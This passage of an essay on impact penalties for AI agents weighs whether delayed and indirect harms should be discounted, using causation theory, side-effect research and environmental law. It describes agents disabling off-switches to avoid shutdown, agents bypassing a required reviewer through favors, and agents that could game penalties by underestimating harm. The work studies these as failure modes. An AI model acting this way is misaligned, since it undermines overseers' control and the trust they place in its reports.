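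Halpern and Hitchcock explain the difference by ranking the two people's states of mind from most to least typical, with Bob's carelessness first, Anne's negligence second and malice last. The witness for Anne's negligence is a world where she is careful but Bob behaves as he actually did. The witness for Bob's conduct is a world where he behaves well but Anne is still negligent.

If Bob was careless, a world where only he is at fault is more normal than a world where only Anne is, so Anne's negligence is the stronger cause. If he was malicious, the world where only he is at fault becomes the less normal one, and his malice is the stronger cause. How strongly Anne's negligence counts as a cause therefore depends on what Bob did, even though she did the same thing in both versions.

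In the malicious version, the law relieves Anne completely, but under the model her negligence is still a cause of the fire, only a weaker one than Bob's malice. To relieve her completely, a court needs a further rule about how weak a cause can be and still count.

Read strictly, the doctrine differs from a rule about improbability when a deliberate wrong is likely. The two agree about spilled gasoline, since few people who see it will set fire to it. But suppose the purchasing agent orders the cheap solvent knowing that the contractor who collects the waste nearly always dumps it in the river. The doctrine would relieve the agent of responsibility for the fishery, because the contractor chose to dump the waste. On the improbability view, the agent should answer for nearly the whole loss, because the loss was a very likely result of its order.

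### Counting the same uncertainty twice

An impact penalty can include the probability of a harm directly by counting the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the probability that the act will cause it. In the river case, where each link has a 90% chance of holding, the expected loss is 65.6 units. If the designer also applies the distance discount, the penalty is multiplied by 0.512 and falls to 33.6 units.

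If the designer applies the discount because long chains often fail, they have counted the same uncertainty twice. Taking the expected loss already removed 34.4 units for the chance that the chain breaks, and the discount removes another 32 for the same reason.

The second reduction can change the agent's choice. The cheap solvent saves 60 units, but under the expected-loss penalty ordering it leaves the agent 5.6 units worse off, so the agent buys the safer one. With the discount added, the agent is 26.4 units better off ordering the cheap solvent and does so, although the expected harm is still greater than the saving.

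| Probability that each link holds | Expected loss | Expected loss after the distance discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51.2 |
| 0.9 | 65.6 | 33.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

In every row the discount removes the same 49% of the expected loss, whether the harm is certain or unlikely, so it cannot be a correction for uncertainty. On this view, then, a penalty on expected impact needs no further discount for distance.

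A discount could still be useful if the penalty ignored probability. If the agent's inaction rollouts followed only the most likely future, the fishery would close in them and the penalty would include the full 100 units. A discount factor for each link could then stand in for the missing probabilities, but it would have to be 0.9 for all four links and would be wrong for any chain with stronger or weaker links. A yearly discount has the same limitation, since it fits only if the hazard rate, the chance each year that something breaks the chain, stays constant.

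Using probabilities also avoids the problem of how finely to divide events. When the engineer described the river chain as eight links instead of four, the discount cut the penalty from 51 units to 21. Describing the chain in more detail does not make the closure less likely, so each of the eight links must have a higher probability, about 0.95 on average. Their product is still 0.66, and the expected loss remains 65.6 units.

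Delay can also reduce expected impact by giving something else more time to close the fishery before the solvent ruins it. Suppose there is an independent 20% chance that the fishery will close within the two years anyway. The order then raises the probability of closure from 0.2 to about 0.725. With inaction as the baseline, the agent is responsible only for the difference, about 52.5 units. Comparing the outcomes with and without the order already accounts for this reduction, so no separate discount is needed.

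### Wrong and self-serving estimates

One objection is that the probabilities may come from the agent, whose estimates could be wrong. Small errors compound along a chain. If the agent thinks each link in the river case has a 0.8 chance of holding when the true figure is 0.9, it will estimate the expected loss at 41 units instead of 66 and order the cheap solvent to save 60. For a chain of ten links, the same error would reduce the estimate from 35 units to 11, so the penalty would be least reliable for the most distant effects.

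The errors may also be self-serving. If the agent's own estimates determine its penalty, it can score better by underestimating harm. Training that rewards high scores could then favor agents that think harmful chains are unlikely. These agents would also have little reason to look for evidence that the fishery was in danger.

One reply draws on the distinction between responsibility and blame in Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018). He defines an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, it is 1. In the river case, the closure already depends on the order,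 so N is 0 and the order's degree of responsibility for the closure is 1. Its degree of responsibility for the death of the fish is also 1, so by this measure responsibility does not decrease along the chain.

Halpern accounts for uncertainty in the definition of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what a person knows. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the purchasing agent knew when it placed the order that the chain had a 0.66 probability of running, its degree of blame for the closure would be 0.66, which matches the reduction from 100 units to 66.

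The definition can use what the person should have known instead of what he actually knew. In Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that turns out to be fatal, without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor may not be to blame, but Halpern notes that a legal argument may depend more on what he should have known. Designers could likewise calculate a penalty from the probabilities that the available evidence supports, using a separate model whose own reward does not rise when it predicts less harm. California's attorney general also argues from foreseeability in his November 2026 suit against OpenAI, calling the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

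A distance discount would make an underestimate worse. If the agent estimates the expected loss at 41 units when the correct figure is 66, the discount lowers the estimate to 21. Designers who suspect that an agent underestimates the strength of each link should raise its penalty, especially for long chains, where the errors multiply. It is harder to determine what the agent should have known about a chain that nobody has seen before, since a separate model may have no better evidence about it than the agent does.

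## The view that delayed and indirect effects count in full

If the purchasing agent knew, or should have known, that its order would close the fishery, a designer could count all 100 units against it, with no discount for the four causal links or the two-year delay. Researchers who design impact penalties tend to start from this position. They consider a penalty defective if it misses a delayed effect, and several of their proposals are meant to fix this defect.

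On this view, delayed effects count in full because an impact penalty is meant to discourage disruption that the agent's task doesn't require. A disruption that takes two years to appear can be just as unnecessary as an immediate one, and the fishery loses the same 100 units either way.

### The falling vase

Suppose a robot drops a vase from a tall building, and it hits the pavement three time steps later. The penalty counts broken vases and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only the robot's latest action with doing nothing.

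| Steps after letting go | Actual world | Baseline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vase falling, intact | Vase in the robot's grip, intact | 0 |
| 2 | Vase falling, intact | Vase falling, intact | 0 |
| 3 | Vase broken | Vase broken | 0 |

By the time the vase lands, a broken vase is the default outcome, because doing nothing at the third step would not have saved it. The robot therefore receives no penalty at any step.

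A measure of lost options, such as relative reachability, detects some of these cases. If the robot cannot catch a falling vase, it loses every future in which that vase is intact as soon as it lets go, so the first comparison registers a loss. But the measure fails when the agent could still step in. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. One step after the action, the agent has lost no options because it could still take the vase off the belt. If it then does nothing, it loses its last chance to save the vase, but the same happens in the baseline, so the comparison shows no difference.

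The solvent order works the same way. The agent has not yet made the fishery's closure unavoidable while it can still recall the delivery, but the time for a recall runs out in both worlds.

### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues repair the comparison by looking at two futures instead of two moments. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the state of the world after the agent's action, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at that step.
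2. From each of these states, predict the states that follow if the agent does nothing from then on. These two sequences are the inaction rollouts.
3. Give every state in both sequences a value V, such as how easily the agent could reach some particular state from it.
4. Average the values along each sequence, and base the penalty on the difference between the two averages.

The average is a weighted one, called the rollout value:

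(1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here k is the number of steps into the rollout, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. For relative reachability, the designers repeat the calculation for every state the agent might want to reach, and count only the losses.

In the falling vase case, let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. If the robot keeps its grip, the rollout value is 1. If it lets go and the vase breaks K steps into the rollout, the rollout value is 1 − γᴷ. The robot incurs the difference, γᴷ, as a penalty for letting go, the action that causes the vase to break.

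This remedy itself discounts for time, because the penalty is γᴷ and not 1. A permanent harm loses some weight for every step before it appears, even if it is certain to happen. The factor γ keeps the sum over an endless future finite, and a designer can set it close to 1, but the need for a finite sum is no reason to think that later harms matter less.

A designer can avoid this fading by comparing the two rollouts at one later step, which is also simpler to compute but replaces the gradual discount with a cutoff. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out delayed effects after the chosen step. If each step were a month, a comparison nine months after the order could miss a closure that comes after two years.

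Rollouts can also count too much. Lindner and colleagues object that rollouts assume the agent never acts again. An agent that jumps, for example, cannot plan its landing in the rollout. If the purchasing agent meant to install a filter on the drain the week after the order arrived, the rollout would leave out the filter, and the penalty would include a closure that the filter would have prevented. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would do next, for example by letting it follow its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The penalty would then depend on how well the designers can predict the agent's later conduct, which training may still be changing.

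Using inaction as the baseline can also hide harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that a default that suits every task is hard to define.

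### An off-switch two steps away

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and calculate how much reward it could collect for each goal after a given action and after doing nothing. The penalty depends on the difference, whether the agent's ability to pursue the goals rises or falls. The paper includes a case in which this one-step comparison greatly understates a delayed effect.

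In the example, the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every time step on which the agent is switched on. The agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. If it disables the switch at once, it can collect a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This is 250 when γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used in their experiments.

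The one-step comparison sets disabling the switch against doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues value that second option at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. But if the agent keeps doing nothing, it shuts down and collects nothing more, so a comparison with the shutdown gives a penalty of 250.

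The one-step comparison goes wrong by assuming an agent that does nothing now will pursue the auxiliary goal perfectly from the next step on. With rollouts, the agent stays inactive long enough for the shutdown to happen in one of the two futures.

Turner and colleagues tested whether this matters in Correction, one of five gridworld tasks. The agent could earn a reward of 1 by reaching a goal square, but only if it disabled an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. The best outcome was for the agent to accept the shutdown and leave the task unfinished. If it disabled the switch, the researchers deducted 2 from a performance score that the agent did not observe.

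Turner and colleagues trained a version without rollouts for 6,000 episodes, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, and averaged its performance over 50 trials. It passed the other four tests but failed Correction, which they attribute to the delayed effect. A version with rollouts, which planned nine steps ahead, passed all five tests.

A rough calculation with the example's numbers and the experiment's settings shows why. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the value of doing nothing, here 249, and multiply the result by 0.67. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal, which brings a penalty of 0.67 and leaves the agent 0.33. Under the one-step comparison, disabling the switch adds a penalty of 0.003, so the agent still gains by doing it. Under the full comparison it adds about 0.67, more than the 0.33 left, so the agent does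 better to accept the shutdown.

The two versions differed in more than rollouts, since the one that passed also had a perfect model of its environment. But another planner with a perfect model failed Correction too. It compared its options with those it had in the starting state, when it was still switched on. This suggests that the comparison with shutdown made the difference.

These experiments date from about 2018 to 2020, early in the research on side effects, and used worlds of a few squares with five possible actions, so they are weak evidence about how a present-day agent would behave. But the error in the one-step penalty is in the arithmetic, so it would recur in any agent whose designers made the same comparison.

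### The red light

The penalty may not prevent a delayed harm even if a rollout predicts the harm correctly and counts it at nearly full weight. Krakovna illustrates this with an agent whose task is to drive along a straight road. The agent has to accelerate first, and the car then moves at a constant speed unless the agent acts. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will drive through the light and hit the pedestrian, so the agent receives the penalty for the collision at that moment. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome and carries no further penalty. Braking would change that default, so if the penalty covers changes in either direction, the agent could be penalized for stopping.

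*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes the same point with a task in which the agent must open a door, which later leads to a broken vase. The rollout includes the vase in the penalty for opening the door, but afterwards the agent has no reason to undo the effect. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline. In the car example, if the agent had done nothing from the start, the car would never have left and the pedestrian would be unharmed, so the agent can still avoid the penalty by stopping.

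The same thing can happen with the solvent. Suppose the factory needs the solvent so badly that ordering it earns the agent 150 units. The agent could later give up 10 units to have the waste collected before it reaches the river. Assume that β is 1, that γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and that collecting the waste carries no penalty of its own.

| Baseline | Score if it leaves the waste | Score if it collects the waste |
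|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 150 − 100 = 50 | 150 − 100 − 10 = 40 |
| Inaction since the start | 150 − 100 = 50 | 150 − 10 = 140 |

Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs a penalty of 100 units when it places the order and cannot reduce that penalty later, so it leaves the waste in the drain. Under the inaction baseline, it collects the waste, and the fishery stays open.

However, the inaction baseline also leads to offsetting, as when the agent puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna describes a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives for the agent to undo its own work. A baseline alone does not distinguish desirable undoing, which removes a by-product of the task such as waste in a drain, from undesirable undoing, which removes the result that the designers wanted.

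Krakovna proposes using the task reward to make the distinction. If the designers reward the agent at every step on which the vase is safe, and not just once for lifting it off the belt, the agent loses reward by putting it back. They can then use the inaction baseline for everything else. The designers have to specify the results they want, which is easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone.

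Where designers cannot write such a reward, they could reset the baseline each time the agent receives its task reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the default world. They would still need rollouts at each reset and at the end of the task, because an agent that finishes its work this month has no later step at which it can be penalized for a fishery that closes in two years.

The inaction baseline doesn't avoid time discounting either. The penalty for the fishery's closure enters the agent's score when the closure happens, so an agent that discounts future rewards also discounts that penalty, while the saving on the solvent is immediate and keeps its full value.

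A compromise is to compare the two worlds over a fixed period after each action. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), this has a milder form of both problems, since the agent may undo its own work within the period and the penalty doesn't count later effects. The review suggests that the compromise may still be worthwhile, because some tasks require a temporary disturbance that the agent should later undo, and a little unwanted undoing may do little harm.

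### Responsibility along a simple chain

The theory of causation gives some support to the designers' practice. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, defined in *Responsibility and Blame*, does not decrease along a simple chain. The outcome depends on every earlier event, so each event has a degree of 1, and the first of 200 dominoes has the same degree as the 199th.

On Chockler and Halpern's definition, full responsibility for the nearest cause takes nothing away from a distant one, because the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. In the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, converting ratings to shares of 100 meant that a larger share for the attacker left a smaller one for the instigator. Chockler and Halpern's degrees also don't depend on the number of links, so describing the chain in more detail would leave every degree at 1.

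Other sufficient causes do reduce responsibility. If a second factory had released enough solvent to kill the fish by itself, the closure would depend on the agent's order only if the second release had not happened. That is one change, so N is 1 and the formula 1/(N + 1) gives the order a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

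If Suzy's rock arrives first, her degree of responsibility depends on how the analyst describes the event. If the model records which rock hits the bottle, her degree is 1, because the analyst can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But Billy's aim was perfect, so it may be unreasonable to consider a case where Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still misses. If the analyst rules that case out, Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

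This measure cannot settle the dispute with Moore, because it counts only the other changes needed. Someone who thinks responsibility fades along a causal chain can reply that the definition leaves out distance from the start. Chockler and Halpern also say they deliberately omit the actor's intentions and available alternatives, both of which seem necessary for moral responsibility.

The more serious objection is that blame, unlike responsibility in their sense, depends on what the actor knew. Actors usually know less about later effects in a causal chain than about earlier ones, so blame often shrinks with distance even though responsibility does not.

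This objection has less force against an impact penalty than against a judgment of blame, because the designers can allow for uncertainty in two ways. They can penalize the agent by the expected loss of 65.6 units when it places the order, or wait and penalize it by 100 units if the fishery closes and nothing if it does not. The average penalty is the same, since the fishery closes in 65.6% of cases. Counting the harm in full when it happens therefore still allows for its improbability.

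Basing the penalty on the actual outcome also avoids relying on the agent's own forecast. An agent that underestimated the risk would still receive the 100-unit penalty if the fishery closed. But its designers would have to wait two years for the result, and the agent might place many similar orders in the meantime.

### Harm that comes late

Elapsed time needs a separate argument, because a harm could matter less when it comes later even if the actor is fully responsible for it. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that lateness alone does not make a harm matter less. They were criticizing the social discount rate, which economists use to decide how much people should give up now for later benefits.

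Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, sets out the usual formula for that rate:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures aversion to inequality between earlier and later people. If later people will be richer, the term ηg lowers the weight of an extra benefit to them. Philosophers object to δ, the rate of pure time preference, which lowers the weight of people's welfare only because it comes later.

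Mogensen reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, saw no reason to discount future well-being just because it comes later. Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time is not the kind of feature that should affect what they are owed, since it doesn't change how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are.

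Mogensen replies that caring more about some people does not require thinking that others have a lower moral status. He cares more about his wife than about strangers, but he does not think that everyone else should favor her too. Similarly, people may be entitled to favor their children over their grandchildren, and their grandchildren over more remote descendants. A positive δ could represent this gradual weakening of family ties.

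Parfit had considered this argument and accepted part of it, but he denied that it could justify discounting every kind of effect. He thought special relationships make no moral difference when someone inflicts a grave harm. That exception would cover much of what an impact penalty is meant to prevent.

Mogensen gives two answers. The first is that large policies affect who is born, so in a few centuries everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under a different policy. On some accounts, such people cannot be victims of the policy, because it did not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. His second answer is that special relationships do matter to the ethics of harm. Many people believe you may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your own child.

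Neither answer helps the purchasing agent. Most of the people who lose their livelihoods when the fishery closes are already alive when the agent places the order, and they are no more distant from its owners two years later. Mogensen grants that the passage of time does not itself justify the discount. Time is a proxy for family distance, much as Moore takes it to be a proxy for the number of events. The argument is more relevant to a canister that poisons a well several generations from now, but even there the discount would depend on the number of generations in between, not the number of links in the causal chain.

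A modest δ would make little difference to the fishery anyway. At the economist William Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year, a two-year delay would reduce the loss from 100 units to about 97.

Another defense of discounting does not depend on partiality. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* argues that a rational decision-maker discounts future welfare to allow for outcomes outside the model. Nicholas Stern, an economist who rejects pure time preference, similarly sets δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. In the river case, an event nobody modeled might close the fishery first or make its closure irrelevant.

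That is a good reason to lower the penalty if the agent's forecast leaves such events out. But it concerns probability, so it belongs in the calculation of expected loss and does not justify a further discount for time.

### A penalty on harm to absent teams

Since the gridworld studies, researchers have also tried penalizing indirect harm by language-model agents. In the October 2026 experiments of *The Helpful Agent Problem*, two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and each could edit only its own files. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned. The rules required it to ask a reviewer, who was unavailable, but the other agent could make the change as a favor.

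In the tasks used to test the penalty, the obvious version of the change broke the software of a team outside the exchange, but a safe version was always possible. The researchers ran one GPT model through 20 sequences of ten tasks under each of four conditions. The last column of the table is the product of the first two figures, which is the share of all tasks that ended in a harmful favor.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that harmed an absent team | Tasks with a harmful favor |
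|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Feedback listing recently edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Feedback identifying the code at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the share of tasks that ended in harm, mostly because the favors agents granted were safer, not because there were fewer of them. If the agents had granted fewer favors that were as risky as before, the share would have fallen only from 34% to 31%. However, the agents that needed help completed their own tasks 70.5% of the time, down from 77.5%.

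These results support penalizing indirect harm, but they do not show whether it should count in full. A smaller penalty for harm that came through a shared file might have worked as well, but the researchers did not try one. The harm also appeared almost at once, so the results do not show whether delay should matter.

The penalty's effect is also uncertain, because the agents in that condition also received repeated messages about the harm they had caused. Feedback that identified the code at fault worked almost as well without any penalty. When agents cause harm because they are unaware of it, tracing and reporting the effects may matter more than the exact weight of the penalty.

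## The view that tracing effects needs a cutoff

The river case has a single causal chain with four links, but a real order for solvent would start thousands. For example, it would put a truck on the road, which would hold up other cars and make the people in them a minute late for whatever they do next. Nobody could list all the consequences, so some people conclude that an impact penalty must stop counting them at some point. Because this argument is practical, people who think responsibility fades with distance and people who think distant harms count in full can both accept a cutoff.

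### Butterfly effects

Krakovna gives the example of a person who takes a different route to work, which changes who is later born. Everything those people do is then a consequence of the route. She points out that no action has a low impact if all such effects count.

This would make a penalty useless. If the cheap solvent and the safer one both greatly change the next century, both incur an enormous penalty, and the 100 units for the fishery barely affect the total. No value of β would then protect the fishery while still letting the agent work.

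An order for solvent is as likely to prevent a distant storm as to cause one, but whether such butterfly effects cancel out depends on what the designers compare. Suppose the chance of a storm that would do 10,000 units of damage is 1% with or without the order. The expected loss from the storm is then 100 units either way, so a penalty on the difference in expected loss is zero.

Now suppose the designers simulate one future with the order and one without it, and penalize any difference between them. If the order reshuffles the weather completely, the storm strikes in exactly one of the two futures about 2% of the time. The average penalty for the storm is then 198 units, almost twice the penalty for closing the fishery, and the safer solvent incurs it too.

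A penalty on expected loss therefore leaves out butterfly effects automatically, because an effect that nobody can predict does not change the forecast. A penalty based on actual outcomes is harder to apply. Investigators could probably work out whether the fishery would have stayed open without the order, but not what the weather would have been.

Krakovna thinks a measure of lost options may also work in a chaotic world. In every version of the future, breaking a vase makes it harder to have an intact vase, however much the versions otherwise differ. But the designers must first choose options that people care about. If they choose them at random, she expects irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules, to dominate the measure.

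Krakovna observes that people avoid the problem by counting only effects that are easy to predict. They hold a man responsible if he walks into a busy street and a car hits him, but not if a brick falls on him from a building as he walks along the pavement, even though he would have been safe if he had stayed at home. She offers this as an intuition rather than an experimental finding. She also warns that an agent exempted from responsibility for hard-to-predict effects might cause butterfly effects on purpose.

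Counting only predictable effects is different from discounting for improbability. An explosion with a one-in-a-thousand chance can be a well-understood risk, and it counts toward the expected loss at a thousandth of its size. With a butterfly effect, the agent has no evidence that its action makes the outcome more or less likely, so it has no change in probability to multiply by the size of the loss.

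### Limits in existing penalties

Existing penalties stop counting effects at some point. In the gridworld experiments by Turner and colleagues, the planning agents' inaction rollouts ended at time step 9, although an episode could last 20 steps. A harm that first appeared at step 12 could affect the penalty only if the events leading to it had changed the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals by step 9.

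The limit caused no problems in the Correction task, where the off-switch took effect after two steps. Some limit on planning is hard to avoid, because with five possible actions at each step there are nearly 2 million sequences of nine actions and about 95 trillion sequences of 20.

Turner points out another limit: if the agent broke a vase on the other side of the planet, the loss would never show up in the calculation. A vase that the agent will never be near makes no difference to its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. This limit involves neither links nor time, since the vase would count for nothing even if it broke at once and with certainty.

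This matters less for Turner's main purpose, keeping agents from gaining power, because gaining power does change what an agent can achieve. It matters a great deal for the fishery, because a purchasing agent has little use for fish. The closure might hardly affect the agent's penalty, even with a rollout long enough to predict the closure.

### Environmental review in the United States

Governments have much more experience with cutoffs than AI researchers do, because officials who review a project's environmental impact must decide which effects to examine. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required U.S. federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency publishes an environmental impact statement.

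An impact penalty discourages an agent from causing harm, but the law lets an agency approve a project even after finding that it will do serious damage. Leaving an effect out of a statement saves officials work and deprives the public of information. An agent whose penalty leaves out an effect can cause it without being penalized.

For decades agencies followed common rules issued by the White House Council on Environmental Quality. In 2020 the Council added a cutoff, telling agencies to generally disregard effects that were remote in time, geographically remote or the product of a lengthy causal chain. It reversed the change in 2022.

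Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part II* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that limits on time or distance would be absurd. A time limit would make agencies ignore cancers that appear decades after exposure, and a distance limit would make them ignore pollution that causes damage many miles downriver. When Congress amended the law in 2023, it required effects to be reasonably foreseeable but did not require them to be close in time or space.

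In 2025, following an executive order from President Trump, the Council withdrew all of the common rules and told agencies to update their own procedures (Kranz and Perls, 2025). In *NEPA Without CEQ*, Behimer and Courchesne describe that year's changes as a series of executive and judicial attacks on the law. The main judicial change was a Supreme Court decision about a railroad.

### The Utah railroad

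The U.S. Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railroad that a group of Utah counties wanted to build from the Uinta Basin, an isolated area rich in oil, to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railroads, prepared a statement of 3,600 pages, including appendices, that covered the effects of building and running the line, such as damage to wetlands.

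The railroad would also make it easier to sell the basin's oil, so companies would probably drill for more of it and refine more on the Gulf Coast. The Board noted these effects but did not analyze them fully. It estimated that the additional oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The upper figure is about Sweden's share. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the effects of drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable and that the Board should have examined them more closely. It threw out the Board's approval of the line.

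On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that courts should let agencies draw any reasonable and "manageable line" around the effects they study. He also held that the law did not require the Board to study the oil wells and refineries, because they were separate projects. In his view, a separate project breaks the chain of proximate causation even when the agency can foresee it.

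Kavanaugh did not base this line on a number of links, miles or years. He wrote that a project's own effects may fall within the law even if they occur far away or much later. One of his examples is run-off into a river that affects fish many miles from the project. The purchasing agent's solvent does much the same thing, so the fishery's closure could still fall inside his line despite the four links and two-year delay.

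Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, reached the same result for a narrower reason. Railroads must carry any lawful cargo on reasonable request, and the Board had no power to refuse a line because of what customers would do with the oil. Information about drilling and refining therefore could not have changed its decision. She criticized the majority for relying largely on policy, and noted that an agency with more power to prevent a harm has a greater duty to examine it.

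Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) questions the idea that a separate project breaks the causal chain. Under ordinary tort law, people can be liable for someone else's later act if they should have foreseen it. For example, a landlord who leaves a lock unrepaired may be liable when a criminal gets in. The Court therefore needed a reason to apply a narrower rule to environmental review.

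### The Surrey oil wells

A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite result on a similar question in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). The case concerned a plan to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in southern England over 20 years. British law required an assessment of the project's "direct and indirect" effects on the climate. The developer counted only emissions from the site. The county council accepted this and granted permission, which Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged.

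The developer estimated that the site would emit about 141,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and called the effect on the climate negligible. The wells would produce about 3.3 million tonnes of oil, and a council officer estimated that burning each tonne would release 3.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The assessment omitted these emissions from burning the oil, which total about 10.6 million tonnes, or 75 times the figure it included.

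The UK Supreme Court ruled for Finch by 3 votes to 2. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, relied on the two sides' agreement that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned. Extracting it was therefore necessary and sufficient for the emissions, and he called this the strongest possible form of causal connection.

The Court of Appeal had thought that refining, transport and sale could reasonably make the emissions seem far removed from the wells. Leggatt disagreed, reasoning that if there is a clear and inexorable path from one event to another, the number of steps along it makes no difference. His reasoning contradicts Moore's view that causation weakens with each intervening event, although Leggatt was interpreting a law on environmental assessment, not proposing a general theory of responsibility.

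The majority did accept the limit that an assessment should not include speculation. Leggatt contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into countless products. The emissions from those products depend on many later decisions, so someone assessing a steelworks might be unable to estimate them meaningfully. This resembles Krakovna's observation that people count only the effects they can easily predict.

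Lord Sales, in a dissent joined by Lord Richards, thought emissions from burning the oil were not effects of the project. Governments deal with such emissions through national policy, and he considered it constitutionally inappropriate for a local planning authority to make decisions based on its own views about them.

The two rulings interpret different laws, and British law expressly covered indirect effects. The facts also differed. Nobody disputed that the Surrey oil would be burned, while the Board called the effects of future drilling in Utah speculative. But that uncertainty does not fully explain the American result, because Kavanaugh said an agency could leave out a separate project even if it was foreseeable.

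### Which reasons apply to an AI agent

Kavanaugh's practical argument was that lawsuits over distant effects had led agencies to write ever longer statements and had delayed many projects, including wind and solar farms. Before approving the railroad, the Board held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Construction had still not begun more than three years after the approval.

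An AI agent could trace many of these effects much faster, so a cutoff that suits a small staff of officials would probably be too restrictive for it. Some of the work would remain, however, because people still have to check what the agent produces, and a long forecast is no easier to check when a machine made it quickly.

Better modeling also gives an agent only limited help in predicting butterfly effects. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow by a roughly constant factor over each interval. If they double every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. A more capable agent can predict further ahead, but its forecasts will still become useless at some point.

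The second argument for a limit is that somebody else is responsible for the effect. Kavanaugh stressed that other agencies regulate oil wells and refineries. The Surrey developer made a similar argument, but Leggatt replied that an effect can have several causes and that several bodies may each have to assess it. He also rejected the claim that the emissions were outside the developer's control. The developer could not decide where anyone burned the oil, but it could prevent the emissions by leaving the oil in the ground.

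For an AI agent, the strength of this argument depends on whether the other body will act. If an inspector tests the factory's drain every day and can stop a leak, the solvent is less likely to reach the river, and a calculation of expected loss already includes this. If no inspector exists, the agent has nobody to leave the problem to. Sotomayor's narrower reason doesn't help the agent either, because the agent, unlike the Board, is free to choose the safer solvent.

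Sales's objection is stronger here. A purchasing agent that refused every order with a large carbon footprint would be setting climate policy for its owners, who may not have given it that authority. An environmental assessment avoids this problem by informing the people who make the decision. An agent could do the same by reporting a distant effect and asking for instructions, whereas a penalty for that effect changes the agent's choice directly.

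Leggatt's argument from inevitability is the easiest to apply. If the agent knows that its order will close the fishery, it can't claim that tracing the effect is too difficult. The argument would also cover more effects as agents improved. An agent might be able to make good estimates of effects that a county council could only guess at, such as the average emissions from a tonne of steel.

The trial judge in the Surrey case worried about this kind of expansion. He thought that if the burning of oil counted, a factory making aircraft parts might have to assess the emissions from flights, and assessments would become unworkable. This is a serious concern for a council, but an agent can predict new effects only when it becomes able to trace them, so its ability to assess effects grows along with the number it has to assess.

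The courts also disagreed about who should set the cutoff. The American majority told judges to defer to agencies. All five British justices refused to leave the question to each council's judgment, because different councils could then give opposite answers about similar projects. Deferring to an AI agent that is penalized for its effects would be riskier, because the agent could gain by setting a narrow cutoff, just as it could by underestimating harm.

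### Effects just beyond the line

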